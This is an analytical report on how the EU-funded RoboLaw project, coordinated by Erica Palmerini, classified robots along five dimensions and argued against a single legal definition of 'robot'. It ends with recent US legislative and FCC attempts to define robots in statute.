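# How the RoboLaw project, coordinated by Erica Palmerini, defined and classified robots

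## The RoboLaw project and why law needs a definition of "robot"

RoboLaw was a European research project on the legal and ethical questions that robots raise. It started in March 2012, and its main result, a set of recommendations to European lawmakers, came out in September 2014. Erica Palmerini, a scholar of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated it. Its members had to settle what they meant by "robot", a word used for factory arms, driverless cars, artificial hands and even some computer programs. They chose to classify robots by five criteria rather than fix a single legal definition. The criteria were use, environment, nature, interaction with humans and autonomy (how far a robot does its task without outside human control).

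### Funding, partners and aims

The project's full title was "Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe: Robotics Facing Law and Ethics". The EU paid nearly four fifths of the cost through the Seventh Framework Programme, its research funding scheme for 2007 to 2013. RoboLaw's *Project Description*, a page on the Munich partner's website, gives the EU contribution as €1,497,966 and the planned duration as 24 months. An article in *The Economist*, excerpted in Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), gives the total cost as €1.9 million and a slightly low figure of €1.4 million for the EU share. The Commission funded the project to get advice on regulation, through a "Science in Society" call under a heading on regulating emerging science and technology.

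*Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) names four partner institutions: Sant'Anna, Tilburg University in the Netherlands, the University of Reading in Britain and the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. It describes RoboLaw as the first project solely on law and robotics to be funded by the Commission's research framework programmes. A fifth university, the Humboldt University of Berlin, also took part. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the official account in the EU's database of research results, credits it with a report on human enhancement, the use of technology to extend human abilities past their usual limits.

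RoboLaw's lawyers worked with engineers, philosophers and other specialists. According to the project's *Other members of consortium*, Sant'Anna contributed experts in private law, public law and human rights, along with engineers from its biorobotics laboratory. Tilburg took part through an institute for law and technology with thirty researchers, about half of them lawyers and the rest from fields such as philosophy, sociology and computer science. The Reading team were systems engineers who had already experimented with technology implanted in the human body. Munich supplied philosophers, who led the work on ethical method. Because the project included implants and software from the start, the group needed a vocabulary that covered much more than factory robots.

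Legal scholars had been writing about intelligent machines since the 1980s, but CORDIS describes much of that work as sketchy and mostly concerned with software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. RoboLaw's members asked whether existing law could cope with the spread of robots, and how robots would affect the norms and values of people in Europe. They surveyed the law in force, comparing several European countries with the United States, Japan and China, and met insurers, carmakers, trade unions and surgeons. They studied four applications closely: automated cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. Their proposals included adjusted insurance rules for driverless vehicles, no-fault compensation for accidents involving prostheses, and a common European approach to human enhancement.

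The results reached the European Parliament on 24 September 2014, when its Legal Affairs Committee held a workshop on five topics likely to occupy EU lawmakers, including robotics. The Parliament published the papers as a compilation by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*. Palmerini and Andrea Bertolini, a private-law researcher at Sant'Anna, wrote the robotics paper. The paper had no official standing, and a disclaimer at the front of the compilation attributes the opinions to the authors. The audience still mattered, because the same committee later drafted the Parliament's own proposals on robots. In April 2016, Sant'Anna Magazine's *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* (2016) presented RoboLaw as a contributor to that drafting, though this is the university's account of its own influence.

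### What a definition does in law

A legal rule attaches a consequence to the things a word covers. For example, a rule might read, "The owner of a robot must insure it against damage to other people." In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, a commentary for technology lawyers, reports that the Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, similar to car insurance, and a supporting fund to ensure that every victim would be compensated.

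Which machines the rule covers depends on how it defines "robot". If the drafters define a robot as a machine that moves around and does its work with no human control, the rule would not cover a delivery vehicle whose remote operator takes over at road crossings. Its owner would not have to buy insurance, and a pedestrian injured by the vehicle might have to sue someone who cannot pay. Manufacturers would also have a reason to keep a token human operator, since a little supervision would exempt their product.

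Suppose the drafters, worried about such gaps, define a robot as any machine that carries out a task under the control of a program. That definition would include washing machines and lifts. Households would have to buy insurance for risks that ordinary liability law already handles, and the authorities would have to enforce a duty that most people would ignore. Someone with a motorised artificial hand would also count as a robot owner and have to insure it.

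That last case shows that even a clear definition that matches the way people talk can put things that need different treatment under one duty. In *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics site Robohub, Bertolini argued that compulsory insurance might work for driverless vehicles because so many people would use them. Prostheses would at first have a much smaller market, and existing liability rules could expose an insurer to high and uncertain costs, so private companies would probably decline to offer policies. Under the imagined rule, the wearer of an artificial hand could have a legal duty to buy insurance that no company offers.

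Existing law leaves some technologies undefined and defines others too broadly. Bertolini pointed out that driverless vehicles would not be allowed on the road until lawmakers defined them and changed the traffic codes to match. In his view, the EU's medical device directive was too broad because it covered everything from a surgical glove to an exoskeleton (a powered frame that a person wears to support movement), which is too wide a range for safety standards that fit any one device. According to Marini (2015), in *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, an Italian legal review of the project's recommendations, the law also needs a definition of "robotic prosthesis" to separate ordinary products from bionic limbs that count as part of the wearer's body.

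Lawmakers can also use a word without defining it. Courts then have to define it, usually after the damage has happened. According to Bertolini, the one answer a judge cannot give is *non liquet*, the old Latin formula for refusing to decide because the law is unclear. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* describes case studies by the legal scholar Ryan Calo in which American courts turned to dictionary definitions of "robot", although the dictionaries often contradicted one another. In one case the jurors had two dictionary definitions to compare.

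Law therefore needs to define "robot" only when a rule uses that word to assign duties, rights or permissions. Many rules that govern robots never use it. If a defective robot vacuum cleaner starts a fire, for example, the victim can claim under European product liability law whether or not the cleaner counts as a robot. Bertolini stressed that every new machine is subject to law from the moment it exists, and argued that the useful question is whether the rules that already apply to it give good results. On that view, a lawmaker should show that some rule ought to cover robots as such before trying to define them.

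### Scope-setting definitions, descriptive definitions and classifications

People who disagree about how to define "robot" often have different tasks in mind. A *scope-setting definition* establishes which things a legal rule applies to. A *descriptive definition* gives readers a rough idea of the subject and has no legal effect. A *classification* sorts things by how they differ.

The da Vinci system, which surgeons use to operate by remote control, illustrates the difference. Under the insurance rule above, a hospital that owns one has to know whether it is a robot, and a wrong answer costs money. A scope-setting definition is meant to settle such questions with a yes or no, and it works badly if it is vague.

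A descriptive definition can be vague because no one's legal liability depends on it. For example, a study of robotics might open by saying that robots are machines that perform tasks, some under direct human control and some without it. That is enough to tell readers that the study may cover surgical systems. The robotics paper in the compilation by Heusel and colleagues contains a definition of this sort, which its author, Bertolini, called "merely descriptive".

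Classifying the da Vinci means recording that it is for surgery, works inside the human body, has a physical form and is controlled by a person throughout. These facts can be useful to a lawyer, and they can be settled even while people disagree about whether the machine is a robot. Leenes and colleagues, who were members of the project, write that the five dimensions on which RoboLaw compares robots may help to assess how far an application counts as a robot, and of what kind, but do not in themselves define the scope of the term.

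If a parliament copied a loose description of robots into an insurance statute, judges would have to use it to decide what the statute covers, whatever its author had intended. The name of a class of robots can also come to determine a law's scope. RoboLaw's researchers recommended that surgeons complete special training and pass an exam before operating with robots. If that became law, "surgical robot" would need a precise definition, and someone would have to decide whether a motorised camera holder is one. A lawmaker who regulates class by class still has to write definitions, though each is narrower and can be written for a particular purpose.

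### The documents and their authors

RoboLaw's treatment of the word "robot" is spread over four texts, which differ in authorship and in purpose.

The earliest is "Taxonomy of Robotic Technologies", a 2013 report by Pericle Salvini of Sant'Anna's BioRobotics Institute, who was also the project's manager. It is deliverable D4.1, one of the pieces of work the consortium owed to its funder. According to CORDIS, sorting robots by type and field of application was meant to help show which differences between them matter to the law.

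The project then produced its main output, the 2014 "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" (deliverable D6.2). The published file is dated 22 September 2014, the day the consortium released it, according to *The Economist*. Marini gives May 2014, which may reflect an earlier version. Tilburg University's record of its participation, *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*, closes on 30 June. For the Guidelines' case studies, Tilburg studied automated cars, Sant'Anna and Munich shared the work on surgical robots, and Sant'Anna covered prostheses and care robots. Before the case studies, the Guidelines set out the taxonomy again, in a passage that The IT Law Wiki, an online reference work, reproduces. The passage attributes the taxonomy to "the RoboLaw project" and not to any individual.

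Bertolini and Palmerini wrote the 2014 Parliament paper, "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe", for the September workshop. The footnotes on its first page, which matter to anyone citing it for Palmerini's views on definition, list who wrote each part. Palmerini wrote chapter 2, on Europe's role in regulation; chapter 3, on fundamental rights and responsible research; section 5.1, on healthcare robots; and chapter 9, on human enhancement. Bertolini wrote the rest, including chapter 4, where he argues against an all-encompassing definition and offers a descriptive one instead. He cites Salvini's 2013 report for the classification criteria.

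The last text is the article "Regulatory challenges of robotics", which presents the project's main conclusions. Ronald Leenes, Palmerini, Bert-Jaap Koops, Bertolini, Salvini and Federica Lucivero published it online in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* on 23 March 2017. This was five weeks after the Parliament's resolution on robotics, but the article grew out of a draft that the consortium had submitted as deliverable D6.3, and CORDIS listed it as due to appear in 2015. Leenes and his colleagues revised the draft before publication, since they discuss a definition of "robot" from a book published in 2016.

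"Palmerini's taxonomy" is a convenient label for the taxonomy of the RoboLaw project, which Palmerini coordinated. Salvini wrote the report that set it out, the consortium adopted it in the Guidelines, and Bertolini presented an argument based on it to the Parliament. Palmerini co-wrote the article that restates it with five others.

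## The five dimensions used to classify robots

RoboLaw's members derived their five dimensions from the features that recur most often in existing definitions of "robot". Many of those definitions require a particular feature. A dictionary that requires a robot to work automatically, for example, excludes a surgical system with a surgeon at the controls. RoboLaw instead classifies machines in part by how much control a person has over them, so it can include both the surgical system and a driverless car.

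According to the 2014 Guidelines, most people think of a robot as something with a body, autonomy and a likeness to human beings. Only the first two became dimensions, though human likeness could come under human-robot interaction because it affects how people respond to a machine. Bertolini writes in *Robots as Products* (2013), a journal article on liability, that users find too close a resemblance unsettling, so designers tend to keep visible signs that the machine is artificial.

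Leenes and colleagues write that the dimensions have "mainly hermeneutic and analytical value", meaning that they help people interpret and analyse robots. They add in a footnote that one could also see the dimensions as attributes of any robot. On that reading, a lawyer asks the same five questions about anything that people already call a robot.

### Definitions and sub-classes

The passage from the Guidelines that The IT Law Wiki reproduces defines each dimension and gives reasons for most of the choices.

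*Use or task* is the purpose a robot is designed for. The Guidelines justify this dimension by the origin of the word "robot", the Czech *robota*, or forced labour, which implies that a robot is there to do a job. They divide uses into industrial and service applications, as does ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary. *Taxonomy and Standards in Robotics* (Haidegger, 2021) reports that the standard defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three programmable axes, for use in industrial automation. A service robot does useful tasks outside industrial automation. "Service" is therefore a leftover category that includes all four applications RoboLaw studied closely.

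The division still matters for safety law. CORDIS explains that industrial robots work in controlled surroundings with trained users, so safety depends directly on how the machine functions. Service robots work in less orderly places, often among untrained people, and their safety depends on how the robot and the people interact.

*Environment* is the space in which the robot acts. Physical environments are space, air, land, water and the human body or other biological surroundings. The only non-physical environment is cyberspace, which lets the classification include softbots (software agents with no body). Palmerini (2017), in *Robótica y derecho*, mentions planetary rovers, deep-sea robots and experimental medical capsules meant to reach sites inside the body. The sub-classes don't distinguish places by how orderly or crowded they are. A fenced-off factory floor, a living room and a motorway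 all count as land, although the safety differences that CORDIS describes depend on such contrasts.

*Nature* is the way in which a robot exists. Embodied robots include machines, hybrid bionic systems, which join biological and mechatronic parts, and biological robots, such as the nanorobots the Guidelines give as an example. Softbots are disembodied. The project did not want to exclude anything because of its material, and it departs furthest from engineering usage on this dimension. Haidegger calls software that takes no action in the physical environment a bot or an agent, and notes that official definitions of "robot" typically exclude biological structures such as nanorobots. Lawyers have a reason to prefer the wider class because, as Palmerini points out, people commonly use softbots for financial transactions, which raises questions about contracts whether or not the program has a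 body.

*Human-robot interaction* covers modes of interaction, interfaces, roles and proximity. The Guidelines name no sub-classes under these four headings, so the dimension serves as a checklist. For the da Vinci, one would record that the surgeon gives commands through a console, that the surgeon is the operator and the patient is the person being treated, and that the instruments are inside the patient while the surgeon sits apart. Palmerini connects the kind of interaction to branches of law, since a robot may injure someone, take part in a contractual relationship or become an implant in someone's body. In the Parliament paper, Palmerini argues that patients' vulnerability and the close contact involved in their care call for stricter standards than devices in general use.

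*Autonomy* is how independent a robot is of a human supervisor while it carries out a task outside a laboratory. Its levels are full autonomy, semi-autonomy and tele-operation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. These levels let the project count both the Google car, an early driverless vehicle, and the da Vinci as robots.

The scale measures human control, not intelligence. Palmerini's example of a simple automatic machine is a refrigerator, which starts its motor when the temperature rises above a set level. It does this without a supervisor, so it would rank above the da Vinci on this dimension. Bertolini separates autonomy in this technical sense from a strong sense, in which a robot would be self-aware and have free will. Bertolini argues that strong autonomy would force a change in liability law, but that technical autonomy alone does not justify one.

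### Differences between the versions

The Guidelines list the dimensions as use, environment, nature, human-robot interaction and autonomy. Bertolini's 2013 article lists them in a different order (nature, autonomy, function, environment, human-robot interaction), and the Parliament paper, the 2017 article and Palmerini's article follow that order. None of these texts ranks the dimensions, so the order has no practical effect.

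The wording can affect how one classifies a device. The Guidelines define use by what the designer intended, while Leenes and colleagues define "task" as the application or service the robot provides. If the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner uses its camera to watch the house, it is still a cleaner by the Guidelines' wording, but by the later wording it is also a surveillance device. Leenes and colleagues also changed "environment" to "operative environment", which refers to contexts of use and so can cover the difference between a home and a factory.

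Leenes and colleagues arguably made the definition of nature worse. They describe it as the material in which the robot manifests itself, which is hard to apply to softbots, though the article still includes them. They also leave out hybrid bionic systems as a sub-class and suggest only that physical robots could be divided into biological and non-biological ones.

For autonomy, they drop the condition about natural environments and describe a spectrum from full autonomy to full human control at a distance, where a tele-operated robot has the lowest level of autonomy. Bertolini's 2013 article also lists "level of autonomy" among the criteria, but elsewhere it treats autonomy as a control mechanism, with tele-operation, tele-presence and supervision as alternatives, so a tele-operated robot has no autonomy in that sense.

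The sources also differ on the number of dimensions. The passage on The IT Law Wiki gives the number of categories as six but lists five. Bertolini listed five in 2013, and the Parliament paper repeats the list. Leenes and colleagues write of "five dimensions", and Palmerini also names five. "Six" is therefore probably a slip, either in the Guidelines or in the wiki's copy. *The laws and ethics of robotics*, a short CORDIS summary of the project, names three criteria and then refers to "other criteria", so it does not settle the count. Bertolini introduces the list with "such as", which leaves room for additions.

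### Five devices compared

The table classifies five devices on all five dimensions. All five do service work, so the use column gives each device's specific task. "(P)" marks placements published by the project or one of its members. The other placements are this report's own, based on the Guidelines' definitions.

| Device | Use | Environment | Nature | Human-robot interaction | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
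| Da Vinci surgical system | Surgery (P) | Human body | Machine (P) | Surgeon gives commands through an interface (P); instruments touch the patient | Tele-operated (P) |
| Driverless car | Driving in public areas (P) | Land | Machine (P) | Carries passengers among other road users | Full (P) |
| Robotic limb prosthesis | Restoring a lost function (P) | Human body and the space around the wearer | Hybrid bionic system (P) | Attached to the wearer, sometimes with a link to the nervous system (P) | Semi-autonomous |
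| Softbot for trading | Financial transactions (P) | Cyberspace (P) | Disembodied (P) | Contact through a screen or data link | Autonomous (P); full or semi, depending on the program |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Household cleaning (P) | Land | Machine (P) | Shares a home with untrained people | Works unattended (P), so full |

The driverless car and the vacuum cleaner have the same entries for environment and nature, and both work without human control. Yet Bertolini wrote in the Parliament paper that a vacuum cleaner operating unattended does not raise the same issues as a driverless vehicle doing so. The table reflects this difference only in the entries for the particular task and the people nearby, which have no fixed list of values. The five dimensions don't cover weight, speed or the harm a robot could do, although these are the most obvious reasons for treating a car more strictly than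 a vacuum cleaner.

### The prosthesis and its wearer

The Guidelines say that hybrid bionic systems consist of biological and mechatronic components, and they give a limb prosthesis as the example. But a motorised hand has no biological components of its own. It fits the description only when someone is wearing it, and then the hybrid seems to be the hand and the wearer together. The project's final report on CORDIS goes further, describing hybrid bionic systems as "human beings who are equipped with robotic technologies", and its examples include prostheses and brain interfaces. Palmerini's later article is closer to the final report, since it applies the idea of the cyborg, part organic and part machine, to people who receive implants.

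If the hybrid system is the person, RoboLaw's classification counts a human being as a kind of robot. That does little harm in a research project, but if a lawmaker adopted the class, a duty to register robots would apply to people with artificial limbs. Counting the wearer as a robot would also conflict with Bertolini's conclusion that robots are products, and so objects of law rather than subjects of it, because no one can treat the wearer as a product. For liability, the robot therefore has to be the prosthesis.

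Other legal questions do concern the combination. If someone deliberately smashes a bionic arm, a court may have to decide whether the act damaged property or injured the wearer. Palmerini argues that advanced prostheses and brain-machine connections give lawyers reason to revise the legal concept of the body and redraw the limits of physical integrity. It would be clearer to class the prosthesis as a machine and record its attachment to the body under human-robot interaction. The division that Leenes and colleagues suggest allows this, since the device is physical and non-biological.

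The choice also affects autonomy, which the Guidelines measure against a human supervisor outside the robot. If the robot is the prosthesis alone, the wearer controls it from outside while its software handles some of the detail of each movement, so it is semi-autonomous, as in the table. If the robot includes the wearer, it has no outside supervisor and would count as fully autonomous simply because a person is part of it.

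### When the driver takes over

A car that drives itself on the motorway and hands control to its driver in town does not fit a single level of autonomy. The Guidelines define autonomy in relation to carrying out a task, which suggests classifying each stretch of driving separately. The car would then be fully autonomous on the motorway and have a different level of autonomy in town.

That something else is hard to identify. The driver controls the car from inside, so this is not tele-operation, and if the driver does all the steering and braking, it is not semi-autonomy either. The spectrum in the 2017 article ends at full human control "at a distance", so it has no place for an ordinary car with a driver. The delivery vehicle imagined earlier is easier to place. Its remote operator takes over at road crossings, so it moves between full autonomy and tele-operation.

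Bertolini noted in 2013 that people could still dispute whether to classify a robot as autonomous if it works without constant supervision but a person could take control when necessary, such as during a malfunction.

The best way to classify a car depends on the legal purpose. A court deciding who is to blame for a crash needs to know who or what was driving at the time. An authority approving a model for sale, or an insurer setting a premium in advance, needs one classification for the whole vehicle and would probably base it on the most independent driving the car can do. RoboLaw's definitions are compatible with both methods.

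### Overlaps between the dimensions

Of the five dimensions, nature and environment overlap most, because disembodied robots act in cyberspace and embodied ones act in the physical world. The Guidelines use softbots as the example of both a disembodied robot and a robot that acts in cyberspace.

Human-robot interaction has no fixed sub-classes. The other four dimensions cover two uses, six environments, four natures and three levels of autonomy, which give 2 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations. Thirty of these put software in a physical environment, and another 18 put an embodied robot in cyberspace. If neither can occur, the overlap between environment and nature leaves 48 combinations, a third of the total, empty.

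Autonomy and human-robot interaction also overlap, because calling the da Vinci tele-operated implies that it has an operator and an interface. Use and environment are less closely linked. Industrial robots usually work in enclosed, orderly spaces, but this reflects how factories use them and could change without any change in the definitions.

Recording a fact under two dimensions does no harm if a lawyer uses the dimensions as a checklist. It matters more if, as Leenes and colleagues suggest, the dimensions may also help to assess how far an application counts as a robot. Adding up a device's scores on the five dimensions would count some facts twice. Most of the scores would also be arbitrary, because cyberspace is no more or less robotic than water, and surgery is no more or less robotic than cleaning. Only autonomy has levels that run from less to more, and even on that dimension the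 refrigerator ranks above the da Vinci.

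## Why the project gave no fixed definition, and what it offered instead

Bertolini made the project's case against a single definition of "robot" twice, in nearly the same words. In the 2013 article on liability, Bertolini called the search for one "a pointless exercise". The 2014 Parliament paper, in the compilation by Heusel and colleagues, has a chapter on the "impossibility" of an all-encompassing definition. Bertolini first criticizes existing definitions, then argues that the differences between robots often matter more for law than what they share. The legal argument is stronger because it would hold even if someone found a satisfactory definition.

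### Dictionaries and experts

Bertolini begins with the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which gives three main senses of "robot": a machine that looks human and performs human acts such as walking or talking, a device that automatically performs complicated and often repetitive tasks, and a mechanism guided by automatic controls. He objects that the entry is too influenced by fiction. Many robots neither walk nor talk, and some are as simple as a vacuum cleaner. Others imitate animals, like Paro, a robot seal that keeps elderly people company. The word comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and Bertolini concludes that it is not a technical term in engineering or in law.

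The complaint about fiction applies only to the sense about human-looking machines. The sense "mechanism guided by automatic controls" does not come from novels or films, but it is too broad because it also describes a central-heating thermostat. Bertolini also quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, whose entry includes web crawlers (programs that index the internet), people who behave mechanically and, in South Africa, traffic lights. A dictionary records every way in which people use a word, so such an entry is a poor guide for a judge deciding one case, though some American courts have used dictionaries for this purpose.

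Researchers write more precise definitions, but Bertolini finds that each suits its author's field and that they contradict one another. Two definitions that the project's members discuss show the problem. Amedeo Santosuosso and two co-authors, writing in an Italian law journal, define a robot as a machine that autonomously performs a job, which excludes the tele-operated da Vinci. The law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart require a robot to show physical agency, which excludes softbots.

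Disagreement of this kind shows that no existing definition suits every purpose, but a lawmaker with one purpose might still write a good one. A standards body that wants fences around factory arms, for example, has no reason to care whether its definition covers trading software.

### Autonomy, a body and human likeness

Leenes and colleagues argue that none of the features usually said to make robots special is necessary or sufficient. These features are autonomy, a physical body that can move and act, and a likeness to human beings. Surgical robots lack autonomy, softbots lack a body, and industrial robots do not look like people.

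Those examples show that a robot can lack any one of these features. Other examples show that having one of them is not enough to make something a robot. For autonomy, Bertolini's chapter gives the example of the automatic cash dispenser, which works unattended and deals with people all day, though hardly anyone would call it a robot. For the other two features, one can add that an ordinary car moves and acts in the physical world and a shop-window dummy looks human, but neither is a robot.

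Many engineers would refuse to count softbots as robots, and if they are right, a physical body is a necessary feature of a robot. The project's reply is that its members wanted an approach that made sense of the different ways in which experts and laypeople use the word, and some of them apply it to software. This reply is awkward for Bertolini, who rejects dictionaries even though they record usage. But the argument does not depend on softbots. Even if every robot had a body, that would not distinguish robots from cars and lifts, and the surgical robot would still be a counterexample to defining robots by autonomy.

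More seriously, testing three features one at a time cannot rule out a definition that combines several features or uses an untested one. In 2013 Bertolini wrote that there "could never be" a satisfactory definition, but the examples cannot prove that.

Palmerini considered one such combination in the article on robotics and law, first published in Italian in 2016. She reports substantial agreement that, technically, robots collect data through sensors, process it, and plan and carry out actions based on what they have learned about their surroundings. Engineers often shorten this to "sense, think, act". The ability to communicate with an operator or to learn is optional.

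This test comes closer to a definition than anything Bertolini accepts, but the da Vinci may not pass it, because the surgeon does the planning while the system captures images and processes the surgeon's hand movements. Yet even a refrigerator passes in a rudimentary way. Palmerini grants that automatic machines and robots lie on a continuum, and that robots differ mainly by being much more complex. A lawmaker who adopted the test would therefore have to say how complex a machine must be to count as a robot.

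Totaro (2023), in *Machine or Robot?*, an article on self-driving vehicles, cites Palmerini's article when describing autonomy as a "typical quality" of robots. Palmerini lists autonomy among several proposed marks of a robot, along with mobility and human shape, but finds all of them too narrow because they would exclude devices like the surgical robot. Totaro's description is compatible with this if "typical" means only "common", as flight is typical of birds although penguins do not fly. Palmerini does think that autonomy and learning deserve close study because they could strain the ordinary rules on liability.

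### Why law can do without a single category

Even if engineers agreed on a definition, Bertolini would deny that lawmakers should write a code for everything it covered, because no technical feature is enough by itself to justify special rules. The ability to learn is his hardest case, since a robot that learns may do things its maker did not foresee. He argues that such a robot is still running a program, or using a freedom that its producer gave it, so learning alone does not take responsibility away from people.

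The reasons for special rules have to come from elsewhere. The Parliament paper mentions market failures, effects on competition, the novelty of a technology, its possible military use and its effect on fundamental rights. Grouping machines by these considerations can give different results from grouping them by their engineering. A surgical robot, a prosthesis and a care robot have little technology in common, and sorting them by autonomy would separate them, but all three serve health and independence. Bertolini argues that lawmakers might favour them for that reason.

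Christophe Leroux and other European researchers took the opposite approach in a 2012 proposal for a policy paper on robotics. They tried to develop rules that would apply to most or all robots. Bertolini cites their work as the approach to avoid.

Palmerini describes a similar dispute from when lawyers began to write about the internet as a separate subject. The American judge Frank Easterbrook compared it to a "law of the horse". People buy and sell horses, horses kick passers-by, and vets treat them carelessly, but contract and liability law cover all of this, so horses don't need their own branch of law. Palmerini accepts the warning with regard to new rules, but still defends studying robots together because they come from one field of research, belong to one growing market, and have makers who are asking for clear rules.

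The project therefore studied robots together but proposed separate rules for different machines. It found that the same issues recurred across them, particularly liability and technical standards.

Bertolini writes only that differences matter more than similarities "at times". A common rule may still be right where many robots create the same risk. Palmerini points out that driverless cars and home-assistance robots both work in private settings, stay close to their users and often exchange data over the internet. One privacy rule could cover both, but it would probably be a rule about connected cameras and sensors, which would also apply to a video doorbell and would not need the word "robot".

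### How the project chose its four case studies

The project instead examined one class of application at a time. According to Palmerini, earlier collaboration between lawyers and engineers in Pisa had also begun with single cases, such as a refuse-collecting robot that was allowed to travel through the streets of Peccioli, a small town nearby. Each case study in the Guidelines begins with an engineers' account of the technology, then discusses the ethical questions, and ends with the law that applies and recommendations for changing it.

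In the Robohub article, Bertolini says the group chose its cases by looking for applications that were new, relevant and likely to have a large effect on society. Palmerini gives similar criteria, with "imminence" in place of relevance, and adds that the selection drew on a method from ETHICBOTS, an earlier European project on the ethics of robotics. Driverless vehicles qualified because they might reduce fatal accidents and change how cities work. Surgical robots, prostheses and care robots qualified partly because a McKinsey study rated them among the most promising technologies for improving people's lives. In the Parliament paper, Bertolini cites the study's estimate that prostheses and exoskeletons could help more than 50 million people with impaired mobility in the developed world.

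The engineers' expertise also limited which robots the project studied. Bertolini acknowledges that the group left out drones, which he expected to change many parts of daily life, and military robots, which have complex political implications. He maintains that the method would work for any robotic device.

The four cases are a narrow test of that claim. Three come from healthcare, and none is a softbot or an industrial robot, although both are counterexamples in the argument against a definition. That the four machines need different rules is good evidence against one code for all robots, but weaker evidence that the method would work for software, where classes of application may be much harder to separate.

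### The working descriptions

RoboLaw's members still had to tell readers roughly what they meant by "robot". They used three descriptions, one of them borrowed, and these differ more than one would expect from a single group.

Leenes and colleagues quote Richards and Smart for an example of a concrete definition, which describes a robot as a constructed system that shows "both physical and mental agency" but is not biologically alive. The agency only has to be apparent to an observer, so applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether a machine really thinks. Leenes and colleagues note that this definition drops human likeness but keeps a physical body and autonomy, two of the features they had just rejected as tests of whether something is a robot.

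Bertolini wrote the second description for the 2013 article and reused it in the Parliament paper. In paraphrase, a robot is a machine with these characteristics:

1. It may have a physical body with which it acts on the world, or it may be intangible, like a program.
2. A person may control it directly or only supervise it, or it may act autonomously.
3. It performs tasks, which may be simple or complex, repetitive or not. It may choose between options that nobody fixed in advance, but only to reach a result, or supply information, that its user, creator or programmer has asked for.
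4. Its tasks may include changing its surroundings, but need not.
5. It may interact and cooperate with people in various ways and to various degrees.

The clauses follow the project's five dimensions, in the order Bertolini gives them. Almost all of them list what a robot may be, so hardly any set a condition that a machine must meet. Without the alternatives, the clauses describe a machine that performs tasks towards an end that a person has chosen, which includes both a dishwasher and a spreadsheet.

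The third description comes from the 2017 article, in which Leenes and colleagues say that the key difference between robots and other devices is the ability to execute a program to carry out specific tasks. People can build a pattern of behaviour into such an object, which can then carry it out. Leenes and colleagues hold that a traffic light that changes colour at regular intervals differs from a driverless car in complexity, not in type. The da Vinci also qualifies because, unlike a knife, it needs a program to follow the surgeon's movements faithfully.

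Programmability is the kind of common feature that Bertolini, one of the article's six authors, had said nobody would find. In 2013 he had quoted the dictionary entry with the South African traffic lights as an example of a misleading definition. In 2017 he and his colleagues used a traffic light as an example of a robot and mentioned the South African usage in a footnote. The article is also internally inconsistent. It describes "some level of autonomy" in its introduction as what binds all forms of robotics together, but in the next section it rejects autonomy as a necessary feature.

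The table applies the three descriptions to five test cases. Answers marked "(P)" come from Leenes and colleagues, and the others are this report's own readings.

| Device | Physical and mental agency, not alive | Bertolini's five clauses | Programmability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci surgical system | Doubtful, since the surgeon decides | Yes | Yes (P) |
| Softbot for trading | No, it has no physical agency | Yes | Yes |
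| Traffic light | Unlikely | Yes | Yes (P) |
| Cash dispenser | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Nanorobot made of biological material | Only if it is not alive | Depends on whether it counts as a machine | Yes (P) |

The programmability test and Richards and Smart's definition differ most clearly on nanorobots. Leenes and colleagues quote the condition that a robot is not alive, and on the following page they allow robots made of biological material. These statements are consistent if the material is lifeless, as a folded strand of DNA would be. But a device built from living cells would pass the programmability test and still not be a robot under Richards and Smart's definition. The same problem arises for the project's hybrid bionic systems if the hybrid includes the wearer, who is alive.

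Bertolini rejected autonomy as a definition partly because it could not distinguish a robot from a cash dispenser, yet his own description cannot do so either. His defence is that he offered only a descriptive definition, not a test. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but his description still admits almost any software and explains little about what robots are. The programmability test is harder to defend, because Leenes and colleagues offered it, if tentatively, as an answer to the question of where robots end and other devices begin. It separates computer-controlled things from hammers and rocks, but it would also count the television, boiler and washing machine in a modern home as robots.

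### Drawing a boundary in a statute

Bertolini accepts that legislators still need definitions, which he calls "a very relevant issue" in the Robohub article. He argues against using one definition for every rule. This is compatible with an inclusive description of robotics that has narrower legal definitions under it, as long as only the narrower ones decide who has which duties.

Narrow definitions have problems of their own, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) shows. The bill, which three members introduced on 3 June, concerns walking robots from China and other "countries of concern". It would give a national security agency a year to decide whether these robots pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency made no decision, the Federal Communications Commission would have to add them to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The bill defines a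 "humanoid or quadruped robot" as a mechanical device that moves over the ground on "2 or 4 articulated limbs" and operates at a distance from a human operator. The device may be autonomous, semi-autonomous or simply responsive to commands, so the bill, like RoboLaw, does not make autonomy a condition.

*Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that the bill's limb count excludes six-legged robots and the increasingly popular machines with two arms and a wheeled base. Such machines can leak data or let in a remote intruder as easily as a two-legged robot. The bill's sponsor, John Moolenaar, had already drafted wider wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, which refers to "1 or more articulated limbs", or limbs combined with wheels. Under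 that wording, a six-legged robot would count as a "humanoid or quadruped robot". A wheeled robot that uses its arms only for gripping might still be excluded, because the test remains how the machine moves over the ground.

Meanwhile, without waiting for Congress, the FCC on 28 July barred new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from receiving the approvals they need for sale in the United States. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FCC bans new foreign produced advanced robotic devices and power inverters* (2026), the term covers mobile mechanical devices that meet certain criteria, the first of which is an ability to move, navigate or avoid obstacles. This definition includes the wheeled humanoids. It also includes household cleaning robots, as Schenck (2026) reported in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners* after the FCC clarified the ban's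 scope.

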